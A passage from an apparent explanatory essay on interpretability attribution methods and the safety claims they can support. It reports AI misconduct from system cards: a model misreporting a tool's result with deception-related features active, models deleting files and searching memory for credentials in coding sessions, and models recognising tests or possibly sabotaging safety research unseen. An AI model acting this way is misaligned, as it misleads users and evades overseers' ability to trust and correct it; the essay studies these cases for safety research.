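| Average characteristics | What the components write |
| Fixed coefficients | Fixed normalization scale or attention weights |
| Reference group | The run that supplies everything held fixed |
| Omitted category | The point from which a component's output is measured, such as zero or its mean |
| Order of replacement | Order in which components are added or patched |

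A baseline run serves as a reference group when it supplies the conditions in which a component is tested. Those conditions come from the counterfactual prompt in denoising and from the original prompt in noising. The two methods gave head 9.6, a name mover in GPT-2, credits of opposite sign, so reversals like those Quintero and colleagues found also occur among attention heads. Their advice to report both directions applies here unchanged.

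The match isn't perfect, because the economist's question already specifies the two groups. An interpretability researcher also has to choose the second run, and there are far more candidates (see "Choosing what a component is compared with").

### What researchers can do with a model but not with a labour market

Economists can't rerun a labour market with one thing changed, so they have to estimate what would have happened. In the heart-rate example, the explained part is −0.007 with a standard error of 0.011, so its true sign is unknown. An interpretability researcher can replace one head's output, run the model again and get the same answer each time, apart from tiny numerical differences. Sampling error arises only when the researcher generalizes from the tested prompts to others.

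Wage data are also incomplete. If men and women differ in something that affects pay but isn't in the data, its effect is included in the unexplained part of the wage gap, so that part isn't a measure of discrimination. By contrast, every contribution to a transformer's final residual stream is recorded. Attribution graphs are an exception, since their error terms contain whatever the features don't capture.

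Another difference is that nobody can assign people to a gender or race to see how their pay changes. Fortin and colleagues give this as one reason for not interpreting the unexplained part as a causal effect. Another reason is that group membership can affect the characteristics. A woman who expects discrimination may choose a different education, and a decomposition then counts the resulting loss of pay as explained. By contrast, patching a head changes nothing earlier in the network, and researchers can record all the later changes.

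Economists who decompose a wage gap assume that men's wages would stay the same if employers began paying women like men, although the whole pay structure might adjust. Transformer researchers similarly hold later components fixed when they measure a component's direct effect. They can avoid this assumption by measuring the total effect, but economists would need a model of the whole market.

Some comparisons are difficult in both fields because they involve cases that rarely occur. Flachaire and Picard cite a study of 1.7 million Swiss employees in which 55% of women in the private sector had no comparable men, judged by the ten characteristics that best predicted men's pay. An economist has to extrapolate to estimate what those women would earn as men. A researcher who sets a head's output to zero can observe the result, even if the state is unnatural.

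Better measurement doesn't settle the choice of reference group. The blood-pressure example has no sampling error and no missing variables, yet it gives −0.4 under one choice and +0.4 under the other. The two credits for head 9.6 likewise come from direct interventions on the same prompts. More precise experiments would measure both credits more accurately but give no reason to prefer either.

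## Which safety claims such sums can support

AI companies now cite interpretability results in their system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and how it was tested. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card*, from September 2025, was the company's first to use mechanistic interpretability tools, and a later card used an attribution graph to explain why a model had misreported a result. A credit that changes with the baseline can support some safety claims quite well and others hardly at all.

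### Five claims, from weakest to strongest

| Claim | What it assumes | What would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing: this component wrote this much toward the answer in this run | The researcher recorded the right vectors and used the right readout direction | Adding up all the credits and comparing the total with the logit |
| Effect: altering this component changes the behaviour by a stated amount | The tested alteration and prompts are like the ones the claim is about | Making the alteration on prompts that played no part in choosing the component |
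| Sufficiency: these components are enough to produce the behaviour | The values that replace all other components don't help with the answer | Replacing all other components and checking that the behaviour survives |
| Exclusivity: no other component can produce the behaviour | There are no backups, including dormant ones | Removing the named components and searching the rest, alone and in combination, for replacements |
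| Absence: the model has no harmful mechanism of a given kind | The search covers every form the mechanism could take and every input that could trigger it | No finite set of experiments, though sampling can limit how often the behaviour occurs |

We can't predict from a writing claim what would happen if the component wrote more. In the toy model, A has a fixed-scale credit of 0.6, but doubling A's output would raise the logit from 0.6 to only 0.83, not 1.2, because the stream would become $(6, 4)$, with a length of 7.21. No stream in this model can produce a logit above 1.

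The effect of removing a component doesn't establish whether that component is sufficient for a behavior. Either of two redundant heads may be enough to produce the behavior, even though removing one changes nothing. In GPT-2, removing the heads that detect a repeated name does change the output, but those heads are not enough on their own.

Exclusivity is much harder to test, since the replacement may be a combination of components. Llama-3.1-8B has 1,024 attention heads, which form 523,776 pairs and about 178 million triples. Researchers can try only some of these, so they can report only how far they searched.

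For absence, the best available evidence is usually statistical. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in a share $p$ of conversations, and a test of $n$ randomly chosen conversations finds no case. The largest $p$ that would still give this result 5% of the time satisfies

$$(1 - p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \quad p \approx \frac{3}{n}.$$

Ten thousand clean conversations are therefore consistent with a rate of up to 0.03%, or 300 cases per million conversations. If the detector catches only half the cases, the limit doubles. The calculation also assumes that the model behaves the same way in tests as in ordinary use, and that nobody is looking for the inputs that trigger the behaviour.

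### Restoring the instruction hierarchy

Chatbot developers usually want the system prompt, which they write, to override the user's message, and both to override text that a tool returns. *Steering Instruction Hierarchies at Inference Time*, from July 2026, uses direct logit attribution to find heads that favour the lower-ranking instruction, then edits what those heads copy.

Suppose the system prompt asks for an answer in English and the user asks for French. The researchers run the model on the prompt and take its most likely first token, say "Je". They then divide each head's credit among the positions it attends to and total the part that comes from the system's instruction, $A$:

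$$\phi_{h,A} = \sum_{t \in A} r_y \cdot \big(\alpha_{h,t}\, W_{O,h}\, v_{h,t}\big).$$

Here $v_{h,t}$ is the value vector that head $h$ copies from position $t$, $\alpha_{h,t}$ is the attention weight, $W_{O,h}$ maps the copied vector into the residual stream, and $r_y$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. The sum for the user's instruction, $\phi_{h,B}$, has the same form.

The researchers flag a head if $\phi_{h,B}$ exceeds $\phi_{h,A}$ by more than a threshold. In flagged heads, they multiply the value vectors from the system's instruction by 3.5 and those from the user's instruction by 0.25, then let the model generate its answer. Groups of heads share value vectors in these models, so flagging one head edits its whole group.

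The table gives results for Llama-3.1-8B on Control Illusion, a benchmark of conflicting instructions. Accuracy is the percentage of answers that followed the system's instruction in the simplest version of the test. The last column gives the percentage of outputs that broke down into repetition.

| Heads edited | Accuracy | Repetitive outputs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.8 | |
| Flagged by direct logit attribution | 83.5 | 0.02 |
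| Flagged by a gradient method | 83.8 | 0.02 |
| All heads | 83.9 | 0.29 |
| A random half of all heads | 58.6 | 0.35 |
| Only the unflagged heads | 5.4 | 0.38 |

The study's writing claim is slightly weaker than it needs to be, because the formula leaves out normalization. Omitting the divisor does little harm here, because the divisor changes only the effective threshold. Omitting the learned gain is riskier, because the gain changes the readout direction and could change which sum is larger, unless the unembedding matrix already includes it. The formula also assigns credit for a single logit instead of the difference between two.

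The evidence for an effect is strong. Editing the flagged heads changed most answers, and editing the others changed almost none. But the researchers measured the size of this effect and didn't predict it from the credits. With everything else held fixed, the edits change the logit of "Je" through one head by

$$2.5\,\phi_{h,A} - 0.75\,\phi_{h,B}.$$

If $\phi_{h,A}$ is 0.2 and $\phi_{h,B}$ is 0.4, the method can flag the head even though the formula predicts that the edit will raise the logit of "Je" by 0.2. The credits help in choosing where to intervene, but they can indicate the wrong direction for the result. In addition, the benchmark scores whole answers of up to 600 tokens, whereas the credits cover only the first token.

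The method flags heads separately for each prompt, so 83.5% is the success rate of the procedure, not the effect of one particular set of heads. The paper leaves open whether the flagged heads form stable and causally meaningful circuits.

The experiment didn't test sufficiency in the sense of the table above. Editing the flagged heads was enough to change the answer, but all the other components were still working normally. Showing that the flagged heads are enough to follow the hierarchy would require replacing the other components' outputs too.

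The failure of the unflagged heads is some evidence for exclusivity, but only for this kind of edit. A random set of the same size as the flagged set would be a better control than a random half of all heads. The similar scores of the two selection methods don't show that they flagged the same heads, though the paper infers this.

A further experiment casts doubt on whether the flagged heads are specialized for authority. The researchers put two conflicting instructions in the user's message, one from a "CEO" and one from an "intern", and reversed the edit to favour the intern. With simple prompts, Llama-3.1-8B followed the higher authority 14.9% of the time, down from 42.1%. The method can therefore strengthen whichever instruction the researcher chooses, which suggests that these heads carry the content of instructions in general.

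The study's results are far from supporting an absence claim. When a tool's output contained a conflicting instruction, Llama-3.1-8B scored 0% both with and without the edits. When the system's and user's instructions agreed, the edits should have changed little, but scores on two safety tests fell from 66.2 to 57.6 and from 64.1 to 56.6.

The work grew out of Zeng's *Who is In Charge?* (2025), which also split the first token's logit between the two instructions. In 25.61% of conflicts between system and user, one instruction raised the logit and the other lowered it. Zeng interpreted this as the model detecting the conflict. But opposite signs could also appear if the model processed each instruction separately and never compared them, so the result supports only a claim about what each instruction contributed to the logit.

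### Two system cards

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) describes automated tests in which the model sometimes misreported what a tool returned. In one case, a tool gave the wrong answer to a maths problem, 492, and the model reported that the tool had returned 491, the correct answer. Features related to bugs and deception were active, so the researchers used an attribution graph to investigate whether the model intended to deceive or there was an innocent explanation.

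The graph contained two routes to different answers. A feature for numbers ending in 92 was active on the tool's result and promoted 492. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active on the user's question, where the model had worked out the answer before it called the tool. This second route determined the model's answer. Anthropic concluded that the model had attended to its earlier calculation and that this was not intentional deception.

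The graph supports a writing claim about where the digits in that one answer came from. The case study describes no experiment that suppressed either feature, so it doesn't support an effect claim.

The graph doesn't support the conclusion about intent. A model deliberately hiding the tool's mistake would also have to get 491 from somewhere, most obviously from its own earlier calculation. The statement that the tool had returned 491 misled the user, and tracing the digits doesn't explain why the model produced that statement.

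Anthropic also reports evidence that complicates the innocent explanation. Features related to deception became active after the model gave the answer. The researchers had trained a copy of the model to describe its internal states in words, and its description of the next token included "The assistant is about to complete a deceptive response." They concluded that, after making its report, the model recognized it as misleading. This interpretation is reasonable, but it relies on the timing of the features and the descriptions as well as on the graph.

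Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) provides stronger evidence because the researchers intervened on the model's activations. Earlier versions of the model sometimes took destructive actions in coding sessions, such as deleting files without being asked. The researchers cut off real transcripts just before such an action, let the model continue them repeatedly, and counted how often it acted destructively. They then ran the test again while adding vectors to the residual stream.

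Vectors for positive emotions, such as "peaceful", made destructive actions more common. Vectors for frustration or careful thinking made them less common, apparently because the model deliberated more before acting. This is a proper effect claim because we know what the researchers altered, which prompts they used, and what they counted. But the transcripts all came from sessions that had gone wrong, so the measured rates don't apply to ordinary sessions.

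Another experiment shows why a claim about an effect has to include the size of the change. In one session, the model had searched a computer's memory for login credentials. When the researchers subtracted a feature for unsafe and risky code, the model stopped searching and tried ordinary methods instead, as expected if the feature promoted the search. But when they added the feature, the model also stopped, because it now recognized the action as unsafe and refused. Anthropic used gradients to identify some of the important features in its investigations, but gradients can't be used to predict that adding and subtracting a feature will have the same result.

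Anthropic also found that the effects of individual features often changed during post-training, the stage that turns a text predictor into an assistant. The experiments used early versions of the model, and Anthropic warns in the card that their behaviour may not match the final version's. Researchers therefore need to retest an effect found in one version on the version that people will use.

### Small credits and confirmed effects

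Safety arguments may also depend on a negative finding, such as that no head contributed to a harmful answer. Small credits are weak evidence for this. *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability* (2026), a study of models that get the sign wrong in mathematical work, found late attention heads in Gemma with no direct credit. Ablating them still changed the wrong sign's margin over the right one on one type of problem, because they acted through later MLP layers.

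More elaborate ways of assigning credit have the same problem. In the intact model, a dormant backup can be indistinguishable from an irrelevant component, and methods such as SHAP can give the same credit to features that models respond to in opposite ways. The worst case is a harmful mechanism that activates only on a trigger, because it does nothing on prompts without the trigger and so correctly receives zero credit on them.

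Disagreement between attribution methods does not undermine a positive finding that researchers have confirmed by intervention. Suppose two methods divide a logit differently, and only one ranks a certain head first. If ablating that head on new prompts changes the answer as predicted, the finding holds whatever credit the other method gave the head, because the credits only helped the researchers decide what to test. New prompts matter because a search through a thousand heads will find some that look important by chance.

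*Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) combines direct logit attribution with ablation to study a model that fills in Sudoku grids, where each row, column and box may contain a digit only once. Attribution suggested that certain heads lower the logits of digits already present in their part of the grid. The researchers then replaced each head's output with its average. For a head assigned to the middle three columns, the suppression effect was 1.43 logits in those columns and −0.17 in the control comparison. For a head assigned to the bottom three rows, the figures were 1.69 and −0.22. The control was necessary because damage to the whole grid would not have supported the proposed role.

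*Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) follows the same procedure for attention heads that seem to be misled by corrupted examples in the prompt. It notes that logit attribution "does not guarantee causal influence" and therefore ablates the heads. This improved performance by 10.33% in relative terms in the best of several settings, so that figure is a poor guide to what a new test would find.

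A confirmed effect can also be too small to use. In *Localization Does Not Imply Steerability*, the strongest single attention head had less than 7% of the joint effect of the MLP layers, and ablating that head corrected no answers. Researchers therefore need to compare the size of an effect with the change a safety measure would need.

I find no way to extend the reply to exclusivity or absence, because confirming one mechanism, or fifty, leaves open whether there are others.

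### Whether interpretability can give assurance against deception

People most want an absence claim about deception, since a deceptive model might behave well during tests. In an April 2025 essay, *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei argued that interpretability could eventually work like a brain scan for models and reveal tendencies to lie or seek power. He set a goal of reliably detecting most model problems by 2027.

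Neel Nanda, who leads an interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more doubtful a month later. He argued in *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI* that neither interpretability nor behavioural tests were likely to be highly reliable safeguards against deception in very capable systems, and recommended interpretability as one layer of defence among several.

The case for looking inside models has become stronger since then, mainly because problems have emerged with behavioural tests. In the system card for Claude Opus 4.6, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, said it found no serious misalignment in early versions. But it declined to give a formal assessment because the model so often mentioned that it might be in a test. In the same card, the UK AI Security Institute warned that a model might sabotage safety research extremely rarely, or only when it was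 confident that nobody would catch it. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card*, a 2026 essay on LessWrong, adds that monitors of a model's written reasoning miss any reasoning the model doesn't write down.

Internal tools can find some of what these tests miss. Anthropic looked for signs that Mythos Preview knew it was in a test and found them in 7.6% of its turns during automated audits. In most of those turns, the model hadn't mentioned being tested. But the main evidence came from another tool, which describes internal states in words and may invent details, according to Anthropic. A second method, based on a direction in the model's activations, agreed only weakly with that tool.

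Neither of these tools divides an output among components, so their successes aren't evidence for additive credits. Attribution graphs do divide it, but the misreported tool result shows how hard it is to infer intent even from a correct account of where a number came from.

Behavioural tests of specific strategies have given some reassurance. Anthropic instructed Mythos Preview to take a specified action, such as using a certain variable name, 1% of the time. A model that could do this with a harmful action might avoid detection in a small test and still cause harm in wide use. In 4,000 attempts per setting, the model never took the action unless the prompt included a random identifier or a method for making a random choice. This result limits one route to hidden misbehaviour in one model, a much narrower finding than that hidden misbehaviour is absent, but one that is much easier to check.

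The disagreement between Amodei and Nanda is partly about the standard of proof. Tools that detect most problems would be very valuable, but assurance against deception also has to cover the problems they miss. Component credits can help with detection by suggesting mechanisms that researchers then confirm. On present evidence, Nanda's view is the better guide to assurance. Anthropic wrote in April 2026 that, without further progress, its methods could easily be inadequate to prevent catastrophic actions by much more advanced systems. *Construct validity of Claude Opus 4.8's system card* makes a similar complaint about a later model but stresses that its criticisms don't show the model is unsafe.

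### Reporting a claim so that others can check it

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes attribution graphs as a source of hypotheses that researchers then test by perturbing the model. For a reader to check such a test, the researchers need to report:

- the baseline, including the prompts that supplied any replacement values
- everything they held fixed, such as normalization scales, attention patterns or later components
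- the result with a substantially different baseline, and with patching in both directions
- the effect of ablating the named components together, along with likely backups, compared with random sets of the same size
- which prompts they used to choose the components and which to test them

Results under different choices matter most when they disagree, as they can when a wage decomposition uses one reference group or the other. Joint ablations can change the conclusion just as much. Removing GPT-2's main name mover heads together with their backups does far more damage than removing either group alone.

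Researchers should also report how often a proposed warning sign appears when nothing goes wrong. *Semantic Gravity Wells* studies why models use a word after being told not to. The model attended more to the forbidden word than to "Do not" in 89.6% of failures and 92.6% of successes, so this pattern is a poor warning sign. A better sign was that the instruction had raised the word's probability, which happened in 27.2% of failures and 12.8% of successes.

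The first version of the paper lacked these comparisons and had several errors in its code. For example, it applied the final normalization twice in the logit lens, and its patching experiments reused a stored state that earlier patches had changed. The corrected version lists the errors and adds automatic checks that the credits sum to the logit, that the logit lens at the last layer matches the model's output, and that a patch that replaces nothing leaves the prediction unchanged. These checks catch mistakes that would make any interpretation meaningless.

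Stating what an intervention replaces also helps readers see which results the set-up guarantees. *Semantic Gravity Wells* replaces the residual stream at the answer position with its value from a run without the prohibition. Replacing it after the last layer must reproduce the other run's prediction, so the rise of 0.38 in the forbidden word's probability isn't evidence for any particular mechanism. Replacing it two or three layers before the end is more informative. When the model had obeyed the prohibition, this raised the probability by only 0.02 to 0.07, so the remaining layers must have restored most of the suppression.

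Measures of success also need checks. In the instruction-hierarchy study, very strong edits could raise the score for resisting malicious instructions just by making the model's text incoherent. Readers can use the count of repetitive outputs to help judge whether this happened.

A checkable claim about Claude Opus 4.6's misreported tool result would need similar detail. The researchers could suppress the feature for numbers ending in 91 at several strengths, do the same for the matching features on new problems, and report how often the model then gives the tool's number. They would also need to count separately how often it tells the user that the tool's answer looks wrong, since that is the count relevant to deception.
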